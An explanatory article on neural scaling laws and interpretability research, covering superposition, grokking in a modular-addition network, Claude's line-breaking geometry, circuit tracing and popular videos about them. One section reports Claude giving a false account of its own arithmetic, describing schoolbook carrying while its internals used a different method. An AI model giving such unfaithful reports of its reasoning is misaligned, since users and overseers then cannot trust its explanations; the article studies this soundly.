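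No model can cross this line, at least for the same kind of text split into the same tokens. The line depends on how predictable the text is, and we can infer little from it about how intelligent a model can become. Its height is also uncertain, because researchers can only estimate it by extending the curves beyond the models they have trained.

Kaplan and colleagues had arrived at a similar number, about 1.7, using a different method. Above roughly 10,000 petaflop-days, their formula for compute predicted a lower loss than their formula for data allowed. They guessed that language models might by then have learned everything reliable that text can teach, but warned that the point could be off by a factor of ten in either direction. The agreement with 1.69 means little, since the two teams used different texts and tokens. Hoffmann's correction also removes most of the conflict between the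 two formulas. If the number of tokens grows with the square root of compute, the loss in the data formula falls with an exponent of 0.0475, almost the same as the compute formula's 0.05.

The floor also means that a small drop in total loss can be a large share of the improvement still possible. With DeepMind's exponents, ten times the compute removes about 30% of the loss above the floor. For a model with a loss of 2.00, which is 0.31 above the floor, that would leave about 0.22 above it and lower the total loss by less than 5%.

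Labs may also run short of text, a problem unrelated to the frontier in Welch's graph. According to the lecture notes *Scaling Laws*, training on the same text repeatedly still helps, but by predictably smaller amounts.

### Is it like the ideal gas law?

Welch's comparison with a gas comes from the 2020 paper. The ideal gas law relates a gas's pressure, volume and temperature without anyone having to track its molecules. Similarly, Kaplan and colleagues could predict loss from model size, data and compute while ignoring most details of the network. For example, a model with 6 wide layers came within 3% of the loss of one with 48 narrower layers.

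But physicists can derive the gas law from the motion of molecules, and its constant is the same for every ideal gas. The constants in the scaling law depend on how a program cuts text into tokens, and the OpenAI team wrote that these constants "do not have a fundamental meaning". The team hoped someone would find a theory from which the formulas follow.

The video seems to present one candidate, based on a viewer's notes titled *Even scaled model cannot cross tthe compute efficent frontier*. The notes use small images of handwritten digits as an example. A 28-by-28-pixel image is a point in a space with 784 dimensions. Nearly all points in that space look like noise. The digits occupy a thin, curved region, called a manifold, where similar images lie close together. More training images fill the region more densely, so the model has smaller gaps to bridge.

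If the region has d dimensions, the typical gap between neighbouring training examples shrinks in proportion to D^(−1/d), where D is the number of examples. In a 2020 paper that Welch lists as a reference, Utkarsh Sharma and Jared Kaplan argued that loss should fall with the fourth power of the gap, and so in proportion to D^(−4/d). OpenAI measured an exponent of 0.095 for data, which would give language about 42 dimensions. In 42 dimensions, halving the gaps takes over 4 trillion times as much data, which would explain why progress along the line takes so much data.

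The theory's weak point is d. If researchers can't measure d independently, they can choose a value that fits any exponent. The theory therefore makes the line's shape plausible but doesn't settle why it has that particular slope.

Neil Gunther, a computer performance analyst, took up the question at a physics conference in March 2025, quoting the words "we don't know why" from Welch's video. His *Does the Efficient Compute Frontier Represent New Physics?* (2026) reproduces the exponent of 0.05 with a model of congested computer queues and concludes that the frontier is not a new law of nature. That may be right, but matching an exponent that others had already measured is weak evidence about its cause.

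### From a conjecture to "MIT Proved It"

Another explanation starts from superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions by using nearly perpendicular directions. In the text of *How might LLMs store facts*, Sanderson and Sun write that this "might explain why model performance seems to scale so well with size". They reason that a space with ten times as many dimensions has room for far more than ten times as many nearly perpendicular directions.

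Nine months later, *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (Liu, Liu and Gore, 2025), by three MIT researchers, presented a version that others could test. The researchers used Anthropic's toy model, in which a small network squeezes many features into a few dimensions and then recovers them. They gave it up to 10,240 features, some much more frequent than others, and varied its width (the number of dimensions). They also controlled how much superposition the network used by changing how training shrinks or stretches the weights.

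With little superposition, the network represented the most frequent features cleanly and ignored the rest. The loss depended on how often the ignored features occurred, and followed a power law only if the frequencies did. With strong superposition, the network represented every feature, and the loss came from their overlaps. This loss was roughly proportional to 1/width for many different frequency distributions.

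The geometry is the same as in Sanderson's faulty demonstration, where the number of dimensions set a minimum for the average squared cosine between directions. When there are many more directions than dimensions, that minimum is close to 1/width, so doubling the width roughly halves the minimum interference. With 50,000 directions, the minimum is 0.00098 in 1,000 dimensions and 0.00048 in 2,000.

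The toy model has the same number of features at every width, and a wider network does better because the features interfere with one another less. Sanderson instead suggests that larger models do better because they can hold many more ideas.

Liu and colleagues then examined four families of real language models, with about 100 million to 70 billion parameters. They treated each token as a feature and measured the overlaps between the vectors that the models use to score possible next tokens. The average squared overlap did fall roughly as 1/width. The part of the loss that depends on model size fell with an exponent of 0.91 ± 0.04, and the Chinchilla results implied 0.88 ± 0.06. Both exponents are slightly below the predicted 1.

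The theory of gaps in the data leaves its exponent open, while this one predicts a number, so the match is more impressive. But the match doesn't establish the cause. Wider models usually have more layers too, so a fit to width alone can't show whether less interference or better processing is responsible. The researchers argue that the two effects should be similar in size, but they don't know the formula for the effect of depth. They also admit that they worked "without rigorously solving the toy model".

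In early 2026, a video called *Why LLMs Will Hit a Wall (MIT Proved It)* covered the paper. The video's description, as reproduced on Video Highlight, dates the paper to January 2026, although it appeared in May 2025, and claims that we are "much closer to the AI 'ceiling' than most people realized". The summary on the same page is more faithful to the research. It explains that wider models have less interference and mentions that smaller models might learn to pack information more efficiently.

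The words "wall" and "proved" don't fit the paper. In its results, the loss keeps falling as models get wider, gradually approaching a floor set by language. Liu and colleagues come closest to describing a wall in the discussion, where they suggest that wider models may soon bring too little improvement for their cost, although nothing prevents anyone from building them. In the Chinchilla models, doubling the width meant about 5.7 times as many parameters. If the training data grows by the same factor, that takes about 33 times the compute, and it roughly halves only the part of the loss that depends on model size. In response, the researchers propose ways to encourage superposition so that smaller models can match larger ones.

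The claim became even less accurate when others repeated it. *The Limits of LLM Scale* (2026), a blog post based on the video, announces a "mathematical proof", gives the paper a false title and credits it to Nelson Elhage and Tom Henighan, who worked on Anthropic's original toy model. The post ends with a note, evidently written by a language model, that the author could not find the paper.

*The wall confronting large language models* (Coveney and Succi, 2025) argues that scaling laws severely limit how far language models can reduce the uncertainty of their predictions, and that making them reliable enough for science is therefore intractable. This is a stronger claim than Liu's team makes. Because the exponents in the scaling laws are small, removing errors by scaling alone would take an enormous amount of compute. But scientists can also check a model's answers with other tools, such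 as programs that verify proofs, so reliability doesn't have to depend only on the model's own predictions.

### Lower loss and greater ability

All these formulas predict loss, and a small change in loss can accompany a large change in what a model can do. Suppose one token in a thousand is the answer to an arithmetic problem, and a model's probability for the right answer rises from 10% to 90%. The model has learned arithmetic, but its average loss falls by only 0.0022, too little to notice on Welch's graph. Kaplan and colleagues warned about this in 2020. They compared loss to an economy's smooth growth, which doesn't show which new technologies are behind it.

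Two models with the same loss can also differ in ability. Liu and colleagues suggest that they may differ in reasoning or in how much they gain from reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and is rewarded for solving them. The 2020 formula covers only the earlier stage, when a model learns to predict text.

Loss and perplexity are also hard to compare between models that cut text into tokens differently. If one model's tokens are twice as long as another's and both predict the same text equally well, the first has twice the loss per token, so its perplexity is 29 when the other's is 5.4. Measuring loss per character would fix this, but it would still miss much of what a model gains from reinforcement learning, which can make it much better at solving problems even if it gets no better at predicting text.

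## Which models can researchers explain completely?

Researchers can predict a model's loss, but they can currently explain only a few very small networks almost completely. In large networks, they can explain only single behaviours. Welch Labs' *The moment we stopped understanding AI* (July 2024) places a turning point in 2012, and its *The most complex model we actually understand* (December 2025) implies that understanding stops at some level of complexity.

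### What AlexNet's layers respond to

AlexNet is a network that sorts photographs into 1,000 categories, such as "hot dog" and "aircraft carrier". Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton built it at the University of Toronto, and it won the ImageNet image-recognition competition in 2012. The previous year's winner used methods such as SIFT, an algorithm that experts designed by hand to find distinctive points in an image. AlexNet instead learned its 60 million parameters from 1.3 million labelled photographs.

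Welch Labs' video seems to have no public transcript, but several detailed summaries agree on what it shows. It begins with the filters in AlexNet's first layer. A filter is a small grid of weights that the network slides across the image, taking the dot product with each patch. The results form an activation map, which is bright wherever the patch resembles the filter. Anyone can display the first layer's 96 filters as small colour pictures, because they cover red, green and blue. Every filter started as random noise, but many now show edges at various angles and others show blobs of colour.

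This direct method fails at the second layer because the filters there take the 96 activation maps as input, and nobody can picture an image with 96 colour channels. It therefore works only for the first layer, whose filters are 11 pixels square and together hold about 35,000 weights, less than a thousandth of the network.

The video then describes indirect methods for studying deeper layers. Researchers can search for the photographs that activate a filter most strongly, or start from noise and adjust the pixels to maximize the filter's activation. These methods reveal a filter for faces in the fifth layer, although the training labels do not include faces.

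Near its output, AlexNet reduces each image to a vector of 4,096 numbers. Images with similar vectors usually show similar things, so the nearest neighbours of an elephant are other elephants, even if the pixels look different. To make an activation atlas, researchers flatten many activation vectors like these into a two-dimensional map, keep similar ones close together, and generate a synthetic image for each part of the map. In the video, zebras gradually turn into tigers, then leopards, then rabbits.

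An activation atlas flattens many dimensions into two, so it can't preserve all the distances between vectors. The atlas in the video's references, which Carter and colleagues published in 2019, seems to map InceptionV1, a later network from Google, rather than AlexNet. Welch Labs sells posters of it named after mixed4c and mixed5b, which are layers of InceptionV1.

Features of image models are easier to interpret than those of language models, mainly because people can recognise a picture at a glance but need time to read and compare snippets of text. Researchers can also adjust pixels gradually to produce a synthetic image, but they cannot change one word gradually into another. Image models' advantage shrinks in deeper layers, where filters and activation maps become less interpretable, according to a viewer's notes on the video. The best-matching photographs can also mislead if a neuron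 is polysemantic, because they may show only one of the things it responds to.

The title is accurate in one respect. SIFT's designers could say what each step was for because they had chosen it, whereas nobody chose AlexNet's filters. But nobody chose the filters in LeNet-5 either, a network with about 60,000 parameters that Yann LeCun trained to read handwritten digits in the 1990s. In 2012, AlexNet beat the hand-built systems and the field switched to learned networks. The commenter who objected that people have understood AI better and better since AlexNet has a good case, because the articles that the video cites for its synthetic images and its atlas date from 2017 and 2019.

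### A network that adds like a clock

The small network in the December 2025 video only does addition modulo 113, which works like a clock with 113 hours. For example, 70 + 60 is 130, which is one full turn plus 17, so the answer is 17.

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Nanda, Chan and colleagues trained a transformer with one attention block and one MLP on this task. The model has 512 neurons and, going by its dimensions, about 227,000 parameters. GPT-3 has roughly 770,000 times as many. The team trained the model on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers and tested it on the rest.

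The network memorised the training pairs within about 1,400 epochs, or passes through the training data, but it still failed on most of the pairs it had not seen. Its accuracy on those pairs rose to nearly 100% after around 10,000 epochs. Researchers call this delayed success grokking, after a word for profound understanding in a 1961 novel by Robert Heinlein. According to notes on the Welch Labs video, an OpenAI team discovered it by accident in 2021, when a researcher went on vacation and left a model training.

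Nanda and colleagues worked out what the network had learned by examining its weights and activations. The method has four steps:

1. The network turns each number a into a point on a circle with the coordinates cos(wa) and sin(wa). Here w is 2πk/113, and the whole number k is the frequency.
2. It multiplies and combines these coordinates to get the cosine and sine of the sum, using the identities cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb) and sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb).
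3. For every possible answer c, it computes cos(w(a + b − c)), which equals 1 only if c is correct.
4. It repeats this at several frequencies and adds up the scores. The answer with the highest total wins.

The network used the frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. At frequency 14, each step of 1 moves the point 14/113 of the way around the circle, or 44.6 degrees. Leaving out whole turns, 70 is then at 242.1 degrees and 60 at 156.1 degrees. Their cosines are −0.468 and −0.914, and their sines are −0.884 and 0.405. The identity gives

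(−0.468)(−0.914) − (−0.884)(0.405) = 0.786,

which is the cosine of 38.2 degrees. That is also the position of 17, the correct answer.

One frequency isn't enough, because 25 is only 3.2 degrees away from 17 on this circle and scores almost as well. But at frequency 35, 25 is nearly opposite 17. The table gives the scores of four possible answers, assuming all five frequencies count equally.

| Possible answer | Score at frequency 14 | Score at frequency 35 | Total for all five |
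|---|---|---|---|
| 17 (correct) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 5.00 |
| 18 | 0.71 | −0.37 | −1.97 |
| 25 | 1.00 | −0.99 | 1.40 |
| 33 | 0.99 | 0.96 | 2.59 |

No wrong answer scores higher than 33, so the correct one wins easily.

The evidence for this explanation is much stronger than the evidence for anything researchers have found with sparse autoencoders. GPT-4 got worse when OpenAI replaced its activation vectors with an autoencoder's reconstructions. In contrast, when Nanda and colleagues removed everything from their network's output except the patterns their explanation predicts, its loss fell by 70%. When they instead removed the corresponding directions from the MLP's activity, the network did worse than random guessing. They also replaced 433 of the 512 neurons with simple formulas, leaving the 79 that the formulas fitted less well, and the loss rose by only 3%.

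### Progress that accuracy does not show

The network's accuracy on unseen pairs barely improves for thousands of epochs and then rises suddenly. Nanda and colleagues found a way to measure what the network learns in the meantime. They removed the five key frequencies from the output and measured the loss on the training pairs, which they called the excluded loss. Removing these frequencies raises the loss only slightly if the network has memorised its answers, but much more if it adds with circles.

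The excluded loss divides the training into three phases:

- **Memorisation** (up to epoch 1,400). The ordinary training loss and the excluded loss both fall, so the network is learning the training pairs without the key frequencies.
- **Circuit formation** (epochs 1,400 to 9,400). The excluded loss rises, although the losses on training and unseen pairs barely change. The network is gradually switching to the circular method.
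- **Cleanup** (epochs 9,400 to 14,000). The network sheds its memorised answers, and the loss on unseen pairs suddenly drops.

The cause seems to be weight decay, a common training rule that constantly shrinks all the weights. The circular method needs smaller weights than memorising thousands of answers, so weight decay pushes the network towards it. During circuit formation, the memorised answers still interfere with the new method, and the network does well on unseen pairs only once those answers are gone.

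This example shows that a detailed explanation can reveal progress that the usual measurements miss. But researchers can compute the excluded loss only if they already know what kind of solution to look for. Nanda and colleagues also couldn't use their measures to predict when the sudden improvement would come.

Grokking depends on the training conditions. The network did not grok without weight decay or a similar rule, and with enough training pairs it learned them and succeeded on the others at the same time. Google PAIR, a Google group that makes interactive explanations of machine learning, describes the same dependence in models trained on a simpler task. More weight decay made these models skip memorisation, and too much stopped them from learning anything.

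### What Welch's technical notes change

The second step of the method requires the network to multiply, but an MLP only adds up weighted inputs and sets negative values to zero. It can still approximate a product, because (u + v)² contains the term 2uv and several neurons can approximate a square. An attention block can multiply more directly, because it computes a weight for each position and multiplies the information from that position by that weight.

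In the video's description, Welch Labs reports finding more evidence of products in the attention block than in the MLP's neurons, "as suggested by Nanda et al." This overstates the disagreement. Nanda and colleagues write that the attention and MLP layers compute the sums together, and their appendix says two of the four attention heads compute products, one at frequency 35 and the other at 52. The other two heads mostly strengthen the signal, which leaves the MLP to compute the products at the remaining three frequencies.

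Welch also trained a separate network. The notes refer to frequency 4, which isn't among the five in the paper, so attention may do more of the multiplying in Welch's version. The paper's four additional training runs also used different sets of frequencies.

The notes list two omissions, neither of which affects the explanation. First, Welch left a term with a "negative frequency" out of an early breakdown of the network's activity. For whole numbers, this term equals an ordinary product of cosines at frequency 4, so leaving it out makes the product look weaker than it is but doesn't hide any new pattern. Second, the animation at 28:00, in the part about excluded loss, doesn't show the removal of one frequency from the output.

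### How complete is the explanation?

*A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) summarises the result as strong evidence for a "completely understandable algorithm". Later research supports most of the explanation but also shows that other networks solve the same problem differently and that the paper left some of the mechanism unexplained.

In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained similar networks on addition modulo 59. When they replaced normal attention with a version that always treats both numbers equally, the network could no longer multiply in the attention block and learned another method. They called the new method Pizza and the original Clock.

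A Pizza network takes the midpoint between the two points on the circle and doubles its angle. In the worked example, the midpoint between 242.1 and 156.1 degrees is at 199.1 degrees. Doubling that gives 398.2, or 38.2 after a full turn, so the answer is again 17. Unlike Clock, this method fails on a circle where the two numbers are opposite each other, because their midpoint is the centre, which has no angle. The network compensates by using several circles. The one that Zhong and colleagues studied got 32.8% of sums right with only one circle and 91.4% with three.

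The two methods produce different patterns of output scores. In this network, the Pizza formula accounted for about 99% of the variation in the scores from each circle, and the Clock formula for about 75%. A person who knew only the Clock explanation might see the circles in such a network and wrongly conclude that it adds by the Clock method.

Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular addition without black-boxes*, found a gap in both explanations. Earlier researchers had described what goes into the MLP and what comes out, but not how its neurons turn one into the other. For Pizza networks, they found that the neurons together approximate an integral, the area under a curve:

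∫ max(0, cos(s + φ)) cos(t + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos(2s − t).

Here, s is the angle of the midpoint, t is the angle of a possible answer, and φ runs once around the circle. Each neuron has its own value of φ and contributes one thin rectangle to the area. The right-hand side contains 2s, so the sum of the rectangles doubles the angle. This explanation let the team calculate a limit on the MLP's error from its weights, without running the network on every input. They confirmed the pattern in 150 other networks. All of them used constant attention, so the result doesn't fill the same gap for the network in Nanda's paper.

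*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) argues that Clock and Pizza are two versions of one more general method. It compares this method to the Chinese remainder theorem, which identifies a number from its remainders. For example, 10 is the only whole number from 0 to 90 that leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and a remainder of 10 when divided by 13. Similarly, each group of neurons narrows the answer down to a set of candidates, and only the correct answer is in every set. The team found this pattern in networks with one to four layers. Whether two networks use the same method therefore depends partly on how detailed the description is.

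It is also unclear how far the explanation extends to other tasks. *A Toy Model of Universality* proposed that networks use the same method for modular addition and for combining permutations (reorderings of a list). According to McCracken and colleagues, other researchers later trained networks on permutations under the same conditions and found a different mechanism.

None of this explains why training leads to circles. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies the question in a simpler network without attention. Each neuron starts with several frequencies, and the one that is strongest and best aligned at the start comes to dominate. This would explain why networks with different random starting weights end up with different frequencies. However, the proofs use neurons that square their input instead of setting negative inputs to zero.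 *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (October 2026) still describes the question as not fully answered and looks for the cause in the statistics of the training data.

It is reasonable to say that researchers "actually understand" this network if that means they understand the method it uses, rather than every neuron or why training produces that method. The claim that it is the "most complex" cannot be checked, because researchers have no agreed way to rank networks by complexity or to decide when they understand one.

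### How Claude knows when a line is full

The video then spends less than two and a half minutes on a full-size model, Claude 3.5 Haiku. Much of the text used to train language models has lines of a fixed maximum width, so a model has to learn when to start a new line. This is hard because the model receives text as tokens, without their character counts. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) investigates how Claude does it.

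In one of the researchers' examples, lines can be up to 50 characters long and the current line has 42. The next word is "aluminum", which needs ten characters with the space before it and the full stop after it. Only eight characters are left, so Claude should break the line. To get this right, it has to use the length of the current line, the maximum width and the length of a word it hasn't written yet.

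Gurnee and colleagues averaged Claude's activation vectors for each line length from 1 to 150 characters. The 150 averages lie along a twisting curve, and six dimensions capture 95% of the variation between them. Such a curve can keep neighbouring lengths distinct without very long vectors or many dimensions. If Claude represented length by how far a vector extends in one direction, the vectors for long lines would have to be enormous to keep 141 distinct from 142. Giving each length its own perpendicular direction would take 150 dimensions.

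Claude represents the maximum line width on a similar curve. Certain attention heads rotate one curve so that each line length matches a slightly larger width, and these heads respond strongly when the line is almost full. A single head could not distinguish 5 remaining characters from 17, so Claude uses several with different offsets. Claude then represents the remaining space and the length of the next word in nearly perpendicular directions, which makes them easy to compare. The small network also handled numbers as positions on a curve, but it had only one task to learn.

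The team tested the explanation by changing Claude's internal activity. Removing the six dimensions harmed Claude's predictions much more when the next token was a line break than when it was anything else. Replacing the vector for 42 characters with the average vector for another length changed whether Claude broke the line. The researchers also found that some of the counting heads respond to "@@", which marks a position in records of code changes. Inserting it into ordinary text interfered with the heads and disrupted Claude's prediction of a line break.

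Sparse features were essential to this work, despite their weaknesses. The researchers first tried to work without them but made little progress because they didn't know which quantities to look for. They then found ten features, in a dictionary of 10 million, that respond to different ranges of line length, such as 35 to 55 characters. Dictionaries of other sizes contained very similar features, so these ten seem to depend less on the researchers' choices than many other features do. But the researchers couldn't tell what the features meant from example texts alone and had to test them on specially prepared texts. T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* reports a similar problem in open models, where automatic labels often miss the role features play in counting.

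Even for this one behaviour, the explanation is incomplete. Gurnee and colleagues did not study how Claude works out the maximum width from several earlier lines, or how it handles multi-token words or documents whose width varies. They also did not find a comparable geometric explanation for how Claude chooses a word such as "aluminum".

Line breaking is also an unusually favourable case because Claude does it well, a program can check every answer, and the researchers could generate text for any line length. They warn that their geometric approach takes a lot of researchers' time and becomes difficult for concepts that are harder to put on a scale. Researchers can't order examples of deception or harmful intent from 1 to 150, for instance, as they can with line lengths.

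## How do videos present the tracing of a model's reasoning steps?

Explaining how Claude breaks lines took a great deal of work and covered only a single behaviour. Circuit tracing, which Anthropic published in March 2025, is a quicker, rougher way to study a model. It maps which features led to a particular answer, and a practised researcher can usually see the overall picture within one or two hours.

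None of the five 3Blue1Brown and Welch Labs videos is mainly about circuit tracing. Anthropic and outside commentators made videos about circuit-tracing findings. Some commentators concluded from the same paper that models plan ahead, while others concluded that models don't think at all.

### How circuit tracing works

A sparse autoencoder shows which features are active at one point in a model, but not what activated them or what they do next. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) connect features by training a cross-layer transcoder, a network that imitates the model's MLPs. Each of its features reads the residual stream at one layer and can add to the MLP output at that layer and all later ones. The largest version for Claude 3.5 Haiku has 30 million features.

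Replacing the MLPs with these features produces a "replacement model." In a small 18-layer model, the best replacement chose the same next token as the original on 50% of test prompts. The test left out tokens that the original had predicted with more than 80% confidence, which made it harder than ordinary text.

A model that agrees only half the time can't explain a particular answer, so the researchers build a corrected copy for each prompt:

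1. They run the original model and record its attention patterns, which determine how much each position in the text reads from the others. The copy reuses these patterns unchanged.
2. They measure the gap between each MLP's real output and the features' imitation of it, and add the gap back as an "error node". Nobody can interpret these nodes.
3. They calculate how much each active feature contributes to each later feature and to the answer. The result is an attribution graph.
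4. They prune the graph. This typically removes nine tenths of the nodes and loses a fifth of the behaviour that the graph explains.
5. They label the remaining features, group similar ones by hand and draw a simplified diagram.
6. They suppress or swap groups of features in the original model and check whether its answer changes as the diagram predicts.

Fixing the attention patterns makes the third step simple, because each contribution is then the source feature's value times a fixed weight. For example, if a "Dallas" feature has the value 4 and its weight towards a "Texas" feature is 0.5, it contributes 2. If a "state" feature contributes another 0.5 and an error node 0.3, the total is 2.8, and the "Texas" feature takes that value if it is above the feature's threshold.

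The error nodes guarantee that the corrected copy gives the original model's answer on its prompt, but the copy could still reach that answer in a different way, so the last step is essential. Part of that check is guaranteed to succeed, because the researchers hold the altered features fixed up to a chosen layer, which makes direct effects before that layer match the graph. They therefore rely most on changes in the model's answer.

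In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku. When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, Claude answered "Austin". The graph contains a path from Dallas to Texas and another from Texas and "capital" to Austin. When the researchers replaced the Texas features with features for California, Claude answered "Sacramento". The graph also has a direct link from Dallas to Austin, so Claude combined the two-step route with a shortcut. According to *ADAG* (2026), other researchers have since found very similar steps in Meta's Llama 3.1 8B.

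### A rhyme chosen in advance

Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and Claude completed the couplet with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The graph led from "rabbit" back to the line break before the second line, where features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active. Features for the rhyme had activated them. The researchers had expected Claude to improvise, choosing a rhyme only when it reached the end of the line.

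When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features at the line break, Claude wrote a different line that ended in "habit". The planned word also influenced the middle of the original line, because the "rabbit" features promoted comparisons, which helped produce the word "like". In another test, they steered at each token in turn, and only steering at the line break changed the final word.

They then injected "rabbit" or "green" into 25 other poems, and Claude ended the line with the injected word 70% of the time. Some of these lines don't rhyme. After a line about the moon's "gentle light", for example, Claude wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green". The injections show how strongly features at the line break can influence the next line, but the "habit" experiment is better evidence of ordinary planning because Claude switched to a rhyme it had already activated by itself.

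The researchers found features for planned words in only about half the poems they examined. Either the transcoder missed these features in the other poems or Claude doesn't always plan.

Tests on other models have had mixed results. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) trained probes on 1,000 couplets to look for information about the ending of the second line in Qwen, Gemma and Llama models. The larger the model, the better the probes did at the line break compared with the first word of the new line. Probes can show that a model contains this information, but not that the model uses it. *Planning or Improvisation?* (2026) repeated Anthropic's approach with open models and transcoders on a consumer graphics card. It confirmed one of three claims, but not the two that make the result evidence of planning, one of which is that features for the planned word are active before the line begins.

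The author presents this as a failure to find the effect rather than a refutation. Small models may not plan, or the open transcoders may lack the right features. The evidence for planning is therefore good for Claude's rabbit couplet but much weaker for language models in general.

### Two ways of adding at once

Claude adds 36 and 59 using two paths in parallel. A rough path combines "something near 36" with "something near 60" to estimate that the sum is near 92. An exact path uses only the last digits, 6 and 9, to determine that the sum ends in 5. Claude answers 95, the number ending in 5 that is closest to 92.

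The researchers worked out what these features do by running all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 and plotting when each feature was active. The feature for 6 + 9 was also active in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, where adding 36 to 1959 gives the publication year, 1995. When the researchers replaced this feature with the one for 9 + 9, Claude predicted 1998.

Lindsey and colleagues also asked Claude how it had got 95. Claude replied that it had added the ones to get 15, carried the 1 and then added the tens. The graph for this conversation contained the same rough and exact paths as before, so Claude hadn't switched to the schoolbook method. The researchers suggest that models learn to explain sums by imitating explanations in their training text, and learn to do sums by a separate process.

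Claude's explanation was partly right. Looking up 6 + 9 is close to the first step of the schoolbook method, and the researchers point out that many people also know the addition table by heart. But Claude claimed to carry a 1, and the graph shows a rough estimate of the total instead.

### What the method misses

Lindsey and colleagues say the method gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, though they find this hard to measure. The examples they published were successes, and they write that even these capture only a small fraction of what happens inside the model.

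Because the method holds attention patterns fixed, the graph shows what information moved from one word to another, but not why. For instance, when Claude gives the opposite of "small", features for opposites seem to work partly by changing which words attention heads attend to, which the graph cannot show. The researchers call this case a kind of counterexample to their approach. They also warn of a "very significant likelihood" that the method would miss computations that matter for safety.

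### The same paper on video

Anthropic released a polished two-minute video with the papers. In Latent Space's *The Utility of Interpretability*, a long technical interview, Ameisen agrees that the video was meant for a very wide audience.

In a longer video, Anthropic's researchers discuss the findings among themselves. According to the point-by-point summary *Decoding AI Minds*, they cover the rhymes and the addition, and conclude that models think, though not necessarily as people do. They also dispute the idea that a model only works word by word or repeats its training data. That is a fair objection to calling models autocomplete, because the fact that Claude produces one token at a time doesn't show how far ahead it computes. The summary mentions that a model's account of its own reasoning can be false. It doesn't give a success rate for the method, though the researchers may have mentioned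 one.

Joshua Batson, who leads Anthropic's work on circuits, gave a lecture at Stanford named after the paper *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, and it has a full transcript. Batson rejected the common descriptions of language models as matching patterns from training, using only shallow rules, and working one word at a time, but said these were true in one philosophical sense. When a listener asked whether Claude might answer "Austin" simply because the word often appears near "Dallas", Batson first replied that Houston does too. Batson then conceded that "capital" and "Dallas" might be enough without Texas and that some links in the graph were weak, which are qualifications a short video has little room for.

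Physicist Sabine Hossenfelder drew the opposite conclusion in a six-minute video, *New Research Reveals How AI “Thinks” (It Doesn’t)*, on 8 April 2025. The passages quoted in New Savanna's *Sabrina Hossenfelder looks at Claude 3.5 Haiku* (2025) concentrate on addition. Hossenfelder describes Claude's method as "free-associating numbers" until the right one turns up. She takes Claude's false explanation of this method as proof that it has no self-awareness, and concludes that it is "nowhere near conscious". The quoted passages don't mention the paper's limitations.

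Hossenfelder is right that Claude's explanation does not describe how it did the sum. But calling the process "free-associating" leaves out the path that computes the last digit exactly, using something like a memorised table. The video's description also generalises from this one case, claiming that current AI cannot understand its own "thought processes". The paper contains a partial exception. Lindsey and colleagues found features in Claude that distinguish names it knows from names it doesn't, although these may only reflect a guess based on familiarity.

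New Savanna agrees that Claude isn't conscious but rejects the argument that a false report about one's own actions shows a lack of consciousness. In an experiment by the psychologist Jean Piaget, four-year-olds crawled across a room and then described how they had done it. Most got the order in which they had moved their arms and legs wrong, even though they were conscious.

A model that gives a false report of its reasoning may still have reasoned. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* gives good evidence that intermediate steps affect Claude's answers, and someone who means that by "thinking" can say that Claude thinks. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026), a philosophy paper, uses a medical example from the same research in this way. Given a pregnant patient's symptoms, Claude suggested asking about visual disturbances. After the researchers suppressed features for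 its leading diagnosis, Claude suggested asking about appetite, which fitted its second-choice diagnosis. The philosophy paper treats this as a route that resembles understanding, and adds that the graph is only approximate. None of this is evidence about whether Claude has experiences.

Technical treatments tend to spend more time on mechanisms. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model – Review*, an independent written walk-through, explains the transcoders and graphs and compares the work to studying an organism that has grown. The *Latent Space* interview has chapters on open questions and parallel circuits. In it, Ameisen corrects an older story about the Golden Gate Bridge feature, saying it turned out to be more about awe at the bridge's beauty.

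The most enthusiastic titles greatly overstate the paper's findings. The summary of the 2025 video *We Finally Figured Out How AI Actually Works… (not what we thought!)* contradicts the title by opening with the accurate statement that current understanding of AI models is limited.

### A hidden workspace

In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (July 2026), Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic described a different way to read intermediate steps. They looked for activity that makes Claude likely to say a particular word at some point, even if it isn't about to.

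Their tool, the Jacobian lens, takes its name from a mathematical table that lists how much each entry of an output changes after a small change to each entry of an input. For every layer, they calculated

J = average of (change in a final activation vector ÷ change in a vector at this layer).

The average covers 1,000 prompts and many positions in each, including later positions that the change can affect. To read an activation vector, the researchers multiply it by J and pass the result through the step the model uses to turn its last vector into word scores. The highest-scoring words are the reading. The researchers averaged because a vector may lead to a word in one prompt for reasons specific to that prompt, and they wanted to know what the vector generally disposes Claude to say.

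Every token in Claude's vocabulary gets its own direction. The researchers define the J-space as all the vectors built from a few of these directions, usually no more than 25. The J-space accounts for at most a tenth of the variance in Claude's activity at any layer.

Some of the readings are words for things that appear in neither the prompt nor the answer. When Claude was asked to work out 3² − 2 silently while copying a sentence about a painting, it wrote only the sentence, but the lens showed "nine" and, in later layers, "seven".

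The researchers then exchanged one word's direction for another's and left the rest of the vector alone. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), the public account, gives these examples:

| Task | Swap | Normal answer | Answer after the swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legs on the animal that spins webs | spider → ant | 8 | 6 |
| Capital of France | France → China | Paris | Beijing |
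| Continent of France | France → China | Europe | Asia |
| Famous author in the language of a Spanish passage | Spanish → French | García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
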